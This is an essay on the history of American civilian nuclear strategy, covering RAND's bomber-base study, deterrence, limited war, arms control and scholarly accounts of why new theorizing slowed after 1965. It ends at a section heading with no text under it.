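# Why new thinking in American nuclear strategy slowed after 1965

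## What was the golden age of nuclear strategy?

The golden age of nuclear strategy was a period of rapid theorizing about nuclear weapons by American civilians, which Walt (1991), in *The Renaissance of Security Studies*, dates from 1955 to 1965. A small number of people, many of them at the RAND Corporation in California, worked out most of its basic concepts: second-strike forces, limited war, bargaining through shared risk, escalation, and arms control. The academic field of security studies, which Walt defines as the study of the threat, use and control of military force, grew up around this work.

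Far fewer new concepts appeared after about 1965. Explanations fall into two groups. The exhaustion explanation is that the strategists had answered their main questions, or had reached questions that their theory could not answer. The institutional explanation is that the slowdown came from changes in who employed and paid the strategists, what information they could see, whether they trained successors, and how other people regarded them.

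### Why civilians led

The civilian strategists who wrote about nuclear war included the economists Thomas Schelling, Henry Rowen and Andrew Marshall, the political scientists Bernard Brodie, William Kaufmann and Henry Kissinger, the physicist Herman Kahn, and the mathematician Albert Wohlstetter. Marshall later said that RAND had no more than about 25 "real strategists". Rowen quotes him in a chapter of Zarate and Sokolski's *Nuclear Heuristics* (2009), a collection of writings by and about Wohlstetter and his wife Roberta.

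Before the war, military officers made strategy, and the few scholars who wrote about it were mostly historians. Brodie criticized this arrangement in a 1949 article, which Betts (1997) revisits in *Should Strategic Studies Survive?*, arguing that officers were too absorbed in tactics and technology to think hard about strategy. He said analysts should approach it as economists approach a budget, by asking how to get the most from limited means. Civilians also had no service doctrine to defend and could attack one without risking a promotion.

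But civilians could lead mainly because nobody had fought a nuclear war. Military officers learn chiefly from experience, and here they had almost none. The United States had bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with no risk of retaliation, so even those attacks were little guide to a war between two nuclear powers. Alain Enthoven, a RAND economist who later worked in the Pentagon, once told an officer, "General, I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." Betts calls the remark arrogant, though it was true.

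The civilians did not start with much expertise either. James Digby, a former radar officer who spent forty years at RAND, recalls in *Project AIR FORCE* (1996), a RAND anniversary volume, that most of the early staff knew little about formal air strategy. One colleague had the library order the works of Sun Tzu, and another organized games of Kriegspiel, a form of blind chess. But they were trained in deduction, which was useful because everything beyond the hard facts of fission, fusion and ballistics had to be reasoned out. They often used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what an opponent chooses. Their conclusions were hard to check. Walt complains that the early books offered no systematic evidence for their recommendations, though he grants that much of the relevant information was secret and that no record of two-sided nuclear war existed.

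### Project RAND and its method

General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, wanted to keep the civilian scientists who had helped in the war. In 1946 his service agreed to spend $10 million over four years on Project RAND, a loosely defined study of intercontinental warfare housed in the Douglas Aircraft Company. Within two years the project employed more than two hundred professionals, from aerodynamicists to psychologists (Hounshell 1997, *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*). Housing the Air Force's advisers in an aircraft company created an obvious conflict of interest, so in May 1948 RAND became an independent nonprofit corporation, with a large interest-free loan from the Ford Foundation. The Air Force continued to pay for most of its research.

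RAND's staff liked to call it "a university without students", and its terms with the Air Force gave them room to develop ideas. The mandate covered nearly everything that concerned the Air Force, with special weight on the long term. Analysts could see operations, intelligence and plans, and could talk to the people who made decisions. As far as possible, RAND chose its own subjects. This description of the terms comes from a RAND volume meant to celebrate the partnership, so it calls for some caution, but the historian Hounshell also finds that RAND was fiercely independent.

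Its characteristic method was systems analysis, the comparison of whole military programs by cost and effect under uncertainty. Wartime operations research had dealt with narrower problems, such as how to get better results from bombing raids with the aircraft already in service. A systems analyst treated aircraft, bases, tankers, targets and enemy defenses as a single problem in which any part might change. The first large attempt, a study of strategic bombing under Edwin Paxson, considered more than 400,000 configurations of bombers and bombs. It also exposed what RAND's researchers came to call the specification problem, the difficulty of deciding what to maximize. An analyst could calculate the cheapest way to destroy a list of targets, but the calculation could not show whether destroying them was the right aim.

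Universities were the other main setting. Betts describes centers at Princeton, Columbia, Harvard and MIT that took up security research in the 1950s and 1960s. People and manuscripts moved between these centers and RAND. Kahn was on RAND's staff, but his best-known book came out of the Princeton center, and Schelling held a chair at Harvard after a period as a senior staff member at RAND.

### Deterrence and the bomber bases

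Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect retaliation that would do more harm than the attack could bring in gains. The idea was already old when Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, applied it to the atomic bomb. Brodie argued that the bomb was a weapon for aggressors, as many people believed, only if the aggressor need not fear retaliation. Otherwise even the victor would suffer more physical destruction than any defeated nation in history, and no victory would be worth that. A good chance of retaliation, short of certainty, would be enough to deter an attack. Until then the main purpose of the military establishment had been to win wars, and Brodie concluded: "From now on its chief purpose must be to avert them." The most urgent task was therefore to guarantee the ability to retaliate.

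Brodie saw that the retaliatory force would have to survive the first attack. But in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, he could not work out how much of a particular force would survive a particular attack. A team at RAND did this a few years later, more or less by accident.

In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND to help choose sites for new overseas bases. The Air Force's main bomber, the B-47, could not fly from the United States to the Soviet Union and back without refueling. The analysts started from an Air Force program that had about 1,600 B-47s, including reconnaissance versions. Most of the bomber force would wait on 30 bases at home, and once a war began the combat-ready medium bombers would move to a network of about 70 bases abroad. The expected answer was a better arrangement of overseas bases, judged by how well it would support an American attack.

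Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954), in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, looked at four distances from each base: to the targets, to the best points of entry through Soviet defenses, to the source of supply, and to the places from which the enemy could attack the base. Bases close to Soviet targets were also easier for Soviet bombers to reach, and the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949. So the team shifted from asking which bases would best support an attack to asking which system would keep the most striking power if the enemy bombed its bases.

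They compared four systems. Two based the bombers overseas in wartime, either well forward or further back. The other two kept them in the United States and extended their range, either with tanker aircraft or with stops at overseas refueling points. Bombers based overseas were too vulnerable; under the existing program, most of the force would probably be seriously damaged on the ground. Refueling entirely in the air avoided much of that danger but cost so much that the same money bought a far smaller force. They found ground refueling best because a bomber would spend only a small fraction of its time at the exposed base.

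The team needed a great deal of data to reach its answer. In a 1968 letter that Rowen quotes, Wohlstetter said that the team worked for two years before it issued a summary and three before the final report, and that it covered equipment reliability, radar warning, communications and above all logistics. He also insisted that the theory of deterrence grew out of the study, and that the team had not begun with a theory about vulnerable bombers. This is a participant's memory, but it fits the report, which treats exposure to attack as one cost among several and finds it far larger than the others.

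It is harder to say how much the study changed. Rowen, who co-wrote it, writes that the Air Force had accepted the main recommendation by the end of 1955. Carl Builder, another RAND analyst, recalls strong opposition and persistent salesmanship. According to the 1954 report itself, the Air Force was already moving toward the system that the report preferred, so RAND probably doesn't deserve all the credit. Hounshell also warns that historians have relied so heavily on this one study that they mistake a small part of RAND for the whole. The study is a good example of RAND's strategists at their best, but it isn't typical of most of RAND's work.

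### From the study to a theory

The team then turned to the bases at home, which most people assumed were safe. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) reported that a well-planned surprise attack could prevent the Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force that would carry out a nuclear attack, from retaliating on a large scale. Radar coverage had large holes, and the bombers would take too long to get away. Buying more bombers would not help much, since one atomic bomb from an obsolete aircraft could destroy many modern ones on the ground. A large, unprotected force might even make an attack more likely, because if the Soviet Union could win only by striking first, it would have a strong reason to do so. The team proposed some fifty measures, including better warning, shelters and spare airfields, which would cost about 5 percent of planned spending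 on the command and its defense.

The same work produced the "fail-safe" procedure, in which bombers would take off on an ambiguous warning and turn back unless they received a definite order to continue. This protected them from a surprise attack without committing the country to war on a false alarm.

Wohlstetter (1958) put the argument before the public in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, and *Foreign Affairs* printed a shorter version in 1959. He disputed the common belief that once both sides had hydrogen bombs, neither could attack. Deterrence, he wrote, requires a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and still retaliate. He listed six hurdles for such a force. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defenses, and destroy its targets despite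 shelters and evacuation. The risks of failure compound because the force must clear every hurdle. To take invented numbers, a bomber with an independent 80 percent chance of clearing each of the last five would destroy its target only about one time in three.

The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter answered that each bomber would have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of surviving an attack by those missiles, even if all ten were dispersed and heavily sheltered. Brodie had held that deterrence required only a good chance of retaliation, and Wohlstetter complained that nobody had calculated that chance.

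Outsiders were at a disadvantage in such arguments. The columnist Joseph Alsop thought an attacker would have to hit at least 400 American bomber bases in NATO countries, but according to Wohlstetter that was more than ten times too many. Patrick Blackett, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, wrote in 1956 that a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile seemed unlikely. Such a bomb was already expected, but that was secret, and much of Blackett's optimism depended on there being no such bomb.

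### Limited war, bargaining and escalation

A secure second-strike force deters an attack on its owner, but it is less clear whether it protects anyone else. In 1954 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles declared that the United States would back up local defenses with "massive retaliatory power". This policy, soon known as massive retaliation, was a form of extended deterrence, the threat of nuclear retaliation to protect allies as well as oneself. As Soviet forces grew, the threat became harder to believe, because carrying it out over a small war would risk the destruction of American cities.

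One response was the theory of limited war, in which both sides hold back some of their weapons or spare some targets. Kaufmann wrote about it in 1956, and Robert Osgood and Kissinger did so in 1957. Kissinger went furthest, arguing that the two sides might fight with nuclear weapons in Europe without attacking American or Soviet territory. Wohlstetter doubted that such limits would hold, because events would move too fast, local commanders would need authority to fire, and sudden reverses would tempt the loser to escalate. He wanted NATO to have enough non-nuclear forces to defend Europe.

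Schelling asked how a threat could work if carrying it out would be suicidal. His answer, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966), was that a government can threaten to raise the risk of a war that it would never choose. Suppose that sending troops to a besieged city carries a one-in-fifty chance of fighting that neither side can stop. A threat to send the troops is believable, even though a threat to start an all-out war over the city is hard to believe. Once the troops move, both sides share the danger, and the side willing to bear more of it has the advantage in bargaining. Schelling also took seriously how a war might begin without anyone deciding to start one. He remarked in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) that novelists had so far been more explicit about this in public than analysts had.

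Kahn was more interested in what happens if deterrence fails. *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) distinguished deterring a direct attack on the United States (Type I) from deterring extreme provocations elsewhere (Type II) and lesser provocations (Type III). A summary from the Hudson Institute, the think tank he later founded, describes Type III as tit-for-tat or graduated deterrence. Kahn also imagined a Doomsday Machine that would automatically destroy the world if an enemy crossed a stated line. The machine would be an excellent deterrent if fright were the only measure, but nobody would want one, which shows that a deterrent also has to be controllable and in some proportion to the offense. *On Escalation* (1965) arranged conflict as a ladder of 44 rungs, from a diplomatic crisis to all-out nuclear war, with many places in between where the two sides might stop.

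### Arms control and the size of the force

If vulnerable forces invite attack, each side has an interest in keeping the other's forces safe. Soviet leaders would have a reason to fire early in a crisis if the United States could destroy all their missiles, and the Americans, knowing this, would have a reason to fire even earlier. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

*Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, based arms control on the common interest of potential enemies in avoiding a war. It left open whether the best agreement would reduce weapons, change how the two sides deployed them, or even increase some kinds. Disarmament, by contrast, aims for fewer weapons. Under Schelling and Halperin's approach, a treaty that left both sides with more missiles in places safer from attack could count as a success.

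Some of the strategists' proposals conflicted. Kaufmann's briefings of 1959 and 1960 argued for counterforce, aiming nuclear weapons at the enemy's forces rather than its cities. Counterforce might spare civilians and make American promises to Europe more believable, but it also threatened the forces that arms control was supposed to make safe. Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961 and brought several RAND analysts into the Pentagon, was at first interested in counterforce. He later settled on assured destruction as the standard for sizing American forces, based on how much damage they could do to the Soviet Union after absorbing a first strike. Enthoven later stressed, in a passage that Zarate and Sokolski reprint, that this was a test of whether the force was adequate and did not describe how the United States would use it in a war. The military had a secret plan for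 fighting a nuclear war, the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP, which it first drew up in 1960.

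## Did new theorizing really slow down after 1965?

"Decline" can mean at least four things here. Scholars might publish less about nuclear weapons and war. They might publish as much as ever but introduce fewer new basic concepts. Officials might stop listening to scholars. Or the work might continue in secret.

Publications, influence and new concepts don't have to decline together. In the 1970s the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published a series of monographs that applied systems analysis to the defense budget. Betts says they influenced policy debates in Washington but were never meant to advance theory. Those years were therefore decent for publications and influence but poor for new concepts. The open literature can also mislead about when new work was done. Someone who read only that literature would have dated RAND's work on vulnerable bombers to Wohlstetter's public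 version of 1958, about four years late.

### Two accounts of the decline

Walt holds that the first wave of security studies ended in the mid-1960s, and he gives several causes. One is that the theory had reached something of a dead end. Strategists understood the central questions about deterrence fairly well, even if they had not fully resolved them, and the remaining questions seemed impossible to settle with existing theory. His example is the familiar tradeoff over first-strike forces, which might make extended deterrence more believable but also made war more likely. Strategists could describe this tradeoff using deterrence theory but could not resolve it. People went on arguing about doctrines and weapons, but Walt thinks further progress required new concepts or better analytical tools.

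New theorizing also slowed because the first generation trained few successors. Wohlstetter at the University of Chicago and Kaufmann at MIT had protégés, but these were more likely to become consultants or government officials than professors. The Vietnam War cast doubt on systems analysis and bargaining theory, and made the whole subject unfashionable in many universities. Détente, the easing of relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, made the study of war seem less important. As the American economic position weakened, scholars of international relations became more interested in trade and economic interdependence.

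Security scholars did have one new tool in these years, organization theory, which they used to study how bureaucracies buy weapons and make decisions. Walt considers this work the period's main accomplishment. But he doesn't think it reversed the decline, because it was mostly about how governments carry out policy and less about strategy or the likelihood of war.

Walt does not rank these causes, and they would have taken effect at different speeds. A dead end in the theory would reduce the number of new concepts right away but might not affect other kinds of writing. A shortage of students could not have had much effect in 1965, because the missing students would have done most of their writing in the 1970s. Détente also came mainly in the 1970s, so it may have delayed a recovery, but it can't have stopped anyone from theorizing in 1965.

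Betts describes two cycles of academic interest in war. The first began around the time of the Korean War and lasted through the 1960s. For about a decade after that, he finds, universities did little serious work on military affairs apart from arms control. The second cycle began when the Cold War revived at the end of Jimmy Carter's presidency. In his view, academics study war when it looks possible and lose interest, or patience, when it doesn't. The think tank CNAS (2014) describes a similar decline in academic interest in nuclear weapons after the Cold War ended peacefully.

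Betts also mentions changes not on Walt's list. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, many strategists moved from nuclear war to counterinsurgency, where practitioners supplied most of the theory. Economists had been central to deterrence theory, but by the 1970s hardly any worked on military affairs in universities. RAND had become more bureaucratic and was no longer the source of theory it had been in the 1950s.

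Walt and Betts differ on when the recovery began. Walt puts it in the mid-1970s, when the Vietnam War ended, the Ford Foundation decided to fund several academic centers, and the journal *International Security* first appeared, in 1976. Betts puts it a few years later. Both could be right if the centers and the journal came first and most of the work followed.

Walt calls the recovery a renaissance, and most of what he praises is better evidence: historical case studies, newly opened archives, and theories that scholars had tested. Betts agrees that the most original research was empirical. But he writes that the first cycle had dealt with basic concepts such as deterrence, stability and credibility, while the second produced "variations on old themes" and studied how particular forces might strengthen or weaken peace. Both men belong to the later generation and had little reason to underrate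 it, so Betts is more believable when he reports that his colleagues were mostly elaborating older ideas.

### What the counts measure

Both accounts rest on wide reading and little counting. Walt does report that the security section of the International Studies Association, a scholarly society, grew from 316 members to 683 between 1980 and 1990, an increase of 116 percent, while the association as a whole grew by 59 percent. That is good evidence of a boom in the 1980s, but the figures start after the trough, so they can't show how deep the trough was.

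In *Are Academic Social Scientists in Thrall of a Cult of the Irrelevant* (2019), the political scientist Michael Desch charts the share of policy-relevant articles in the *American Political Science Review*, a leading journal in the field, from 1906 to 2006. He argues that political scientists became less willing to recommend policies as their field became more "scientific". Accounts of his argument differ on the dates. According to the Bush School's *Cult of the Irrelevant with Michael C. Desch* (2019), a summary of one of his talks, recommendations peaked during the Second World War and had essentially vanished by the early 1960s. The National Interest's *Are Academics Pursuing a Cult of the Irrelevant?*, a review of his book, puts the peak just after the war and the low point in the 1970s.

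Two studies for the journal's centenary in 2006 made counts of this kind. In *The Review's Evolving Relevance for U.S. Foreign Policy 1906–2006*, Bennett and Ikenberry (2006) examined one year of the journal from each decade between 1936 and 2004. Bennett and a doctoral student separately read every substantive article and marked those that addressed current events and considered what the government should do soon. Their reliability score was 0.82, and most of their disagreements concerned descriptive articles from 1936 and 1946. They settled every disagreement in the direction that would weaken their finding, but still found a sharp drop in such articles, beginning in the 1950s.

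In *The Coevolution of American Political Science and the American Political Science Review*, Sigelman (2006) sorted the journal's articles by type. According to Archon Fung's summary of the results, reprinted by the political scientist Henry Farrell, about 20 percent of articles in the Progressive Era and the New Deal period recommended or criticized policies. After 1967, only six of 1,526 did, or about 0.4 percent.

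The drop that Bennett and Ikenberry found in the journal began in the 1950s, just as the golden age of nuclear strategy was getting started. These numbers are therefore a poor guide to when the field declined.

Bennett and Ikenberry report that in the early postwar decades the *Review* carried no articles that tried to make sense of the nuclear revolution. Brodie, Schelling and Wohlstetter published elsewhere, in RAND reports, in books, and in journals such as *World Politics* and *Foreign Affairs*. The *Review* began to give security studies a prominent place only in the 1960s, and by the 1970s it was also publishing articles on arms control. The journal was therefore publishing more on this subject at about the time the field was supposed to be fading.

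The sample also covers only one year per decade, with nothing between 1956 and 1966, so it can't locate a turning point in 1965. Recommending a policy also differs from inventing a concept. Much of *The Strategy of Conflict* is abstract theory about bargaining, which Bennett and Ikenberry would place at the end of their scale furthest from policy, so a year full of such work would have scored poorly.

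Security studies is also not typical of political science. By Desch's figures, 38 percent of the work in *International Security* is relevant to policy, compared with 5 percent of ordinary work in international relations. Desch may well be right about the discipline, but the journal count is a poor substitute for a count of work on nuclear strategy.

A count of journal articles is also a weak measure of influence. When Desch spoke at the Bush School, a Professor Fuhrmann objected that many academics of his generation write newspaper articles, consult for agencies and serve in government. Desch replied that this was mainly true of scholars who came up after the September 11 attacks. But Fuhrmann's objection applies to earlier scholars too. Kissinger had far more power over nuclear policy in office than as an author, and a count of journal articles would not include any of that power.

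Nobody seems to have counted new concepts in nuclear strategy year by year. It would be hard to do, because Kahn's escalation ladder, for example, could count as one idea, as 44, or as an elaboration of limited war. The case for a slowdown in concepts therefore depends on the judgment of people who know the literature and on the dates of the works. The main works run from Brodie's 1946 essay to Schelling's *Arms and Influence* in 1966. Betts finds no comparable set of basic concepts in the second cycle. Such judgments and dates are better evidence on this question than any of the journal counts, though they are not a measurement.

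### Was it a golden age?

Some scholars object to the story of a golden age, a decline and a renaissance. Baldwin (1996), in *Security Studies and the End of the Cold War*, argues that the field's most creative period was the decade from 1945 to 1955, before the supposed golden age. In those years, new courses spread through the colleges, two graduate schools of international affairs opened, and the journals *International Organization* and *World Politics* began. Centers at Yale (later Princeton), Columbia and Chicago worked on national security.

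The scholars of that decade also asked broader questions. They treated security as one value among several, and considered how much prosperity or civil liberty was worth giving up for it. They warned against relying too heavily on weapons when other means might work. After 1955, Baldwin writes, the main question became how to use a particular set of weapons. He calls the resulting theory of deterrence one of the most impressive achievements in the study of international relations, but he thinks the field had to become narrower to produce it.

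In *Renaissance in Security Studies?*, a direct reply to Walt, Kolodziej (1991) objects to Walt's definition of the field, which in practice covers mostly force between states. Kolodziej points out that this definition marginalizes or excludes civil wars, guerrilla warfare, terrorism and governments that murder their own citizens. It also leaves out most non-American thinkers. He argues that, given this definition, it is no surprise that the golden age and the renaissance turn out to be two phases of the Cold War.

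Walt would probably accept part of this. He writes that the Cold War launched the golden age, that the field languished because of détente, and that renewed tension revived it. Kolodziej objects that this pattern results from how the field is defined. If "the field" means the questions RAND was asking about the Soviet Union, it will seem to die when people answer those questions or lose interest in them, no matter how many other scholars are studying war.

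Other scholars were also studying war. Quincy Wright's *A Study of War* (1942), which both critics hold up as a model, came out of a research project that began in 1926 and covered the law, economics, psychology and anthropology of war. Interest in peace research grew in the 1960s and 1970s, and Baldwin thinks this partly made up for the decline in security studies. Walt credits peace researchers with warning about spirals of conflict, and he mentions the Correlates of War Project, a research program on international conflict at the University of Michigan. But he treats this work as separate from security studies, partly because the large academic projects had little effect on policy.

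These objections seriously weaken any claim that Americans stopped thinking about war in 1965, but they weaken the narrower claim about nuclear strategy much less. Baldwin, though a critic of the golden age, accepts that security studies declined for about fifteen years after 1965. He also thinks the work of the 1980s looked much like the work that followed 1955, which is close to Betts's point about variations on old themes.

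Baldwin's history puts the start of the period of invention earlier. Brodie's essay and RAND's study of the bomber bases came before 1955, so the period lasted nearly twenty years, about twice as long as Walt's dates suggest, but it still ended at about the same time.

### What slowed and what didn't

After about 1965, American civilians introduced far fewer new basic concepts of nuclear strategy in the open literature, and the revival of the late 1970s and 1980s did not restore the earlier rate. Academic work on military affairs as a whole also declined, but only for ten or fifteen years, and writing on arms control was largely unaffected. Research on war in Wright's broader sense continued throughout.

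It is harder to tell whether civilian analysts' influence on policy also declined. They still shaped arguments about the defense budget in the 1970s, and their influence in the golden age was probably smaller than it looked. Betts reports that scholars later found in declassified documents that the military had never abandoned counterforce targeting, although mainstream theory and political leaders' rhetoric had rejected it. We cannot tell from the published record whether secret work slowed down as well.

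## Had the ideas run out?

Walt supports his view that the theory had reached a dead end by citing *Strategic Thought in America, 1952-1966*, a 1989 article by the historian Marc Trachtenberg. Trachtenberg admired the strategists. Trachtenberg (2021) recalls in his autobiographical essay *My Story* that the power of Schelling's work overwhelmed him, and that he decided to learn the subject by studying how its main ideas developed.

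According to the exhaustion explanation, strategists had worked out how to deter a nuclear attack on the United States, but their theory could not show how nuclear threats could protect Europe. That left new theorists little to do on the first question, though anyone with a better analytical tool could still take up the second. The ideas that appeared after 1965 are therefore a fair test of the explanation.

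Some evidence from the time suggests that the main positions were already established. In May 1966 the U.S. Naval Institute's *Nuclear Weapons Debate* described an "enormous, new body of literature" and arranged it along a spectrum of schools of thought. Such a classification is easier to make once positions have settled, though officers may simply have needed a guide to so much reading. Schelling (1980), in a new preface to *The Strategy of Conflict*, wrote that his chapter on arms control still covered the Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty as fully and clearly as any other twenty-five pages he had found. He was judging his own work, though he had twenty years of other people's writing to compare it with.

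### Counting the missiles that survive

A small calculation with invented numbers shows why the question of direct attack could look settled. Suppose a country keeps 100 missiles in 100 underground silos. An enemy aims two warheads at each silo, and each warhead has a 0.7 chance of destroying its target. A missile survives only if both warheads fail, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so on average 9 of the 100 missiles survive.

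The number that matters for deterrence is the nine, not the hundred. Wohlstetter had complained in 1958 that people treated the arms race as a problem of matching striking forces, which amounts to comparing the hundred on one side with the hundred on the other. Anyone who has understood why that is wrong can work out the effect of a new weapon by changing a number:

| Change to the example | Calculation | Average number of surviving missiles |
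|---|---|---|
| None | 100 × 0.3² | 9 |
| More accurate warheads, with a 0.9 chance each | 100 × 0.1² | 1 |
| Stronger silos, which cut the chance to 0.5 | 100 × 0.5² | 25 |
| Twice as many silos against the same 200 warheads | 200 × 0.3 | 60 |

In the 1970s both superpowers began putting several warheads on one missile. If each missile carries a single warhead, the attacker in the first row uses 200 missiles to destroy 91. With ten warheads on each, it uses only 20, which gives both sides a much stronger reason to shoot first. This was one of the most important changes in the arms race, but it was an especially bad case of a problem Schelling had already described, the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

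The arithmetic also assumes that the two warheads fail independently. If a shared guidance fault means that they either both hit or both miss, the second warhead adds nothing, and 30 missiles survive instead of nine. An analyst would need test data to know which figure is closer to the truth. That work is hard and valuable, but it is mostly engineering. According to Gavin's *Beyond Deterrence*, much of the Cold War argument about deterrence was over how many weapons to buy, what kinds, and what strategies to use them in, and less over what deterrence was or whether it worked.

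The calculation also can't show whether nine surviving missiles are enough, because that depends on what Soviet leaders would have been willing to lose. McNamara's answer was assured destruction, which he adopted in December 1963 and announced in February 1965, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. War had to be suicidal for both sides, so that neither would have a motive to start one. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz later called American estimates of what deterrence required "absurdly high", as quoted in Francis Gavin's *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019). Waltz and McNamara disagreed about how much was needed, but both accepted that a force able to retaliate deterred an attack.

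### The problem of Europe

Europe was different because extended deterrence might require the United States to strike first. The American Prospect summarizes the orthodox history, in which American leaders considered a first strike only in response to a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. At that point the Soviet Union would not yet have attacked any American city.

Making the American homeland safer through mutual deterrence makes the promise to defend Germany and the rest of Western Europe harder to believe. Mutual deterrence is stable because a first strike would be suicidal, but the promise is believable only if the president might order one.

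Strategists knew several ways to respond. The United States could build enough accurate missiles and defenses to survive a war that it started, but this would make each side more afraid of a surprise attack by the other. It could rely on non-nuclear forces, as Wohlstetter wanted, but these were expensive, and allies might take the change as a sign that the nuclear promise was weakening. Or it could use Schelling's method and threaten to raise the risk of a war that nobody chose. This made the threat more believable, but only if the danger was real, because two governments that kept a crisis perfectly under control would have no risk to bargain with.

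A lack of facts about the other side limited further theorizing of this kind. To take invented numbers again, suppose that losing West Berlin would be 2 percent as bad for Washington as a nuclear war, and that taking the city would be worth 1 percent as much to Moscow as avoiding one. Washington should then accept a risk of war of up to about 2 percent, and Moscow only about 1 percent. If both governments know this, Moscow will expect to back down and should never start the crisis. If the figures are reversed, Washington should back down. The theory therefore gives clear advice only to people who already know how much each side cares, which the two sides are usually still trying to find out in a crisis, when both have a reason to exaggerate.

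A strategist in 1966 could propose a different balance between these dangers but could not show that it was right. No nuclear war had provided any data, and strategists had already deduced about as much as their assumptions allowed. This seems to be the best argument that the field had reached a dead end. The claim that strategists had answered their questions is weaker, because the question they had left open was becoming the main one. Brodie, who had once worried about surprise attack, argued in *Escalation and the Nuclear Option* that general war, if it came, would grow out of lesser, regional conflicts.

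Gavin gives another reason to think the unsolved problem of Europe was important. Deterrence theory is strongest on protection from invasion and conquest, but the United States, with two oceans and weak neighbors, needed little such protection. Its most dangerous nuclear crises concerned Korea, Berlin and Cuba, none of which threatened its survival. He finds very little in the classic literature that explains why such a safe country would threaten nuclear war over these places.

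Many academics nevertheless came to treat the matter as settled. In *Rethinking the Bomb*, Gavin describes a "nuclear revolution" school, which holds that seeking superiority is pointless once both sides can retaliate. By that reasoning, the United States should have settled for a small force meant only for deterrence. Instead, after signing arms control treaties in the 1970s, it deployed the MX and Trident D-5 missiles and spent heavily on finding Soviet submarines. Gavin explains this as a persistent effort to escape vulnerability and keep freedom of action abroad. It shows that the scholars had not persuaded the people who bought the weapons, though they may still have been right about what the government ought to do, since governments can waste money.

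That argument continues. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) criticizes the current administration's nuclear modernization and missile defense plans as consistent with seeking "escalation dominance", the ability to prevail at every level of a conflict. It argues that no president facing a real prospect of nuclear war has believed such dominance was achievable or safe. Strategists had much the same dispute over counterforce in the early 1960s.

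The same disagreement has lasted sixty years, perhaps because the theory was inadequate, or perhaps because the problem has no solution. A promise to commit suicide for an ally may be hard to believe however theorists analyze it. If so, a shortage of clever people after 1965 would not explain why nobody solved the problem, though it might still explain why so few people found anything new to say about it.

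### Desch's dead end

Desch also thinks the strategists reached a dead end, but he blames their priorities. In *The Scientific Strategists Follow the Economists to an Intellectual Dead End*, a chapter on social science and nuclear strategy, he argues that they put logical rigor and sophisticated methods ahead of concrete policy problems. He thinks they still had influence, because they supplied the frameworks through which presidents and senior officials thought about nuclear weapons in a confrontation, but they only sometimes shaped doctrine directly.

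This explanation predicts something different from Trachtenberg's. If the difficulty lay in the problem of Europe, even a theorist who cared deeply about policy would have been stuck, but if it lay in the methods, strategists who returned to practical questions should have made progress.

The record partly supports Desch. In his 1980 preface, Schelling regretted that game theorists had mostly stayed at the mathematical frontier instead of turning to applications, as he had hoped. But RAND's study of the bomber bases was both technically demanding and highly practical, so rigor did not by itself prevent useful work. The strategists who argued over how to defend Europe were also involved in policy. Kaufmann briefed officials on counterforce and Enthoven worked for McNamara, yet they still could not eliminate the tradeoff. Desch's argument explains what happened to game theory in the universities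 better than it explains why strategists stopped making progress on the defense of Europe.

### Organizations, minds and history

Scholars brought new tools to the subject after 1965. Graham Allison (1971) and John Steinbruner (1974) used organization theory to explain government decisions, whereas deterrence theory usually treats a government as one person weighing gains against losses. Allison's book on the Cuban missile crisis showed how much could depend on military routines and on bargaining among officials. Walt classes this literature as work on implementation, and he is mostly right, since it doesn't tell a president what to threaten. But implementation affects what a threat can achieve. If a navy runs a blockade by its standing procedures, the president may underestimate the risk he meant to control.

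Strategists themselves had this idea earlier. James Schlesinger, a RAND economist and later Secretary of Defense, criticized American analysts for ignoring organizational behavior and historical experience in a series of RAND papers that the National Institute for Public Policy (2024) describes. "Strategy," he wrote in 1968, "depends on the image of the foe." He complained that Americans had swung between seeing the Soviets as thugs who understood only force and as urbane partners in détente. He thought both pictures came from imagining a rational adversary who shared American values. So at least one person at RAND was thinking beyond the existing theory within two or three years of its supposed dead end.

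Robert Jervis (1976) wrote about perception and misperception, including the spiral in which each side arms out of fear and the other reads this as aggression. A threat that would deter an aggressor can then provoke a frightened opponent. This is certainly an idea about strategy, because it affects whether a government should make a threat at all. Jervis developed a much fuller theory than earlier writers had, but his ideas were not entirely new. Peace researchers had warned about such spirals by 1962, and Roberta Wohlstetter's study of Pearl Harbor, published that year, was about how officials misread warnings.

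Alexander George and Richard Smoke (1974) compared past attempts at deterrence case by case, asking the same questions of each. Their cases ran from the Berlin blockade of 1948 to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, all before the golden age ended. They mainly added a method and a good deal of evidence. They were skeptical of general rules, and Walt notes that such studies often yielded modest "contingent generalizations", conclusions that hold only under stated conditions. These are useful to policymakers, who always face specific cases, but they apply less widely than a concept like second-strike capability.

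Trachtenberg's own later work is a good example of progress through evidence. In the 1980s he read newly released records of the Cuban missile crisis, and the political scientist John Mearsheimer suggested that he use them to examine three existing arguments about nuclear weapons: that the side with the stronger forces gets its way, that the two arsenals cancel out, and that governments can exploit the risk of escalation. Strategists had made all three arguments by 1966, but unlike Trachtenberg, they couldn't compare them with what Kennedy's advisers had said in private.

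He also concluded from the archives that temporary military advantages, or "windows", had played a very important role between 1945 and 1952, though he had previously doubted that they mattered much in the early Cold War. This was a discovery about nuclear strategy, but the concept was old, so a count of new concepts would leave out some of the best work of the period.

### Who can give the order

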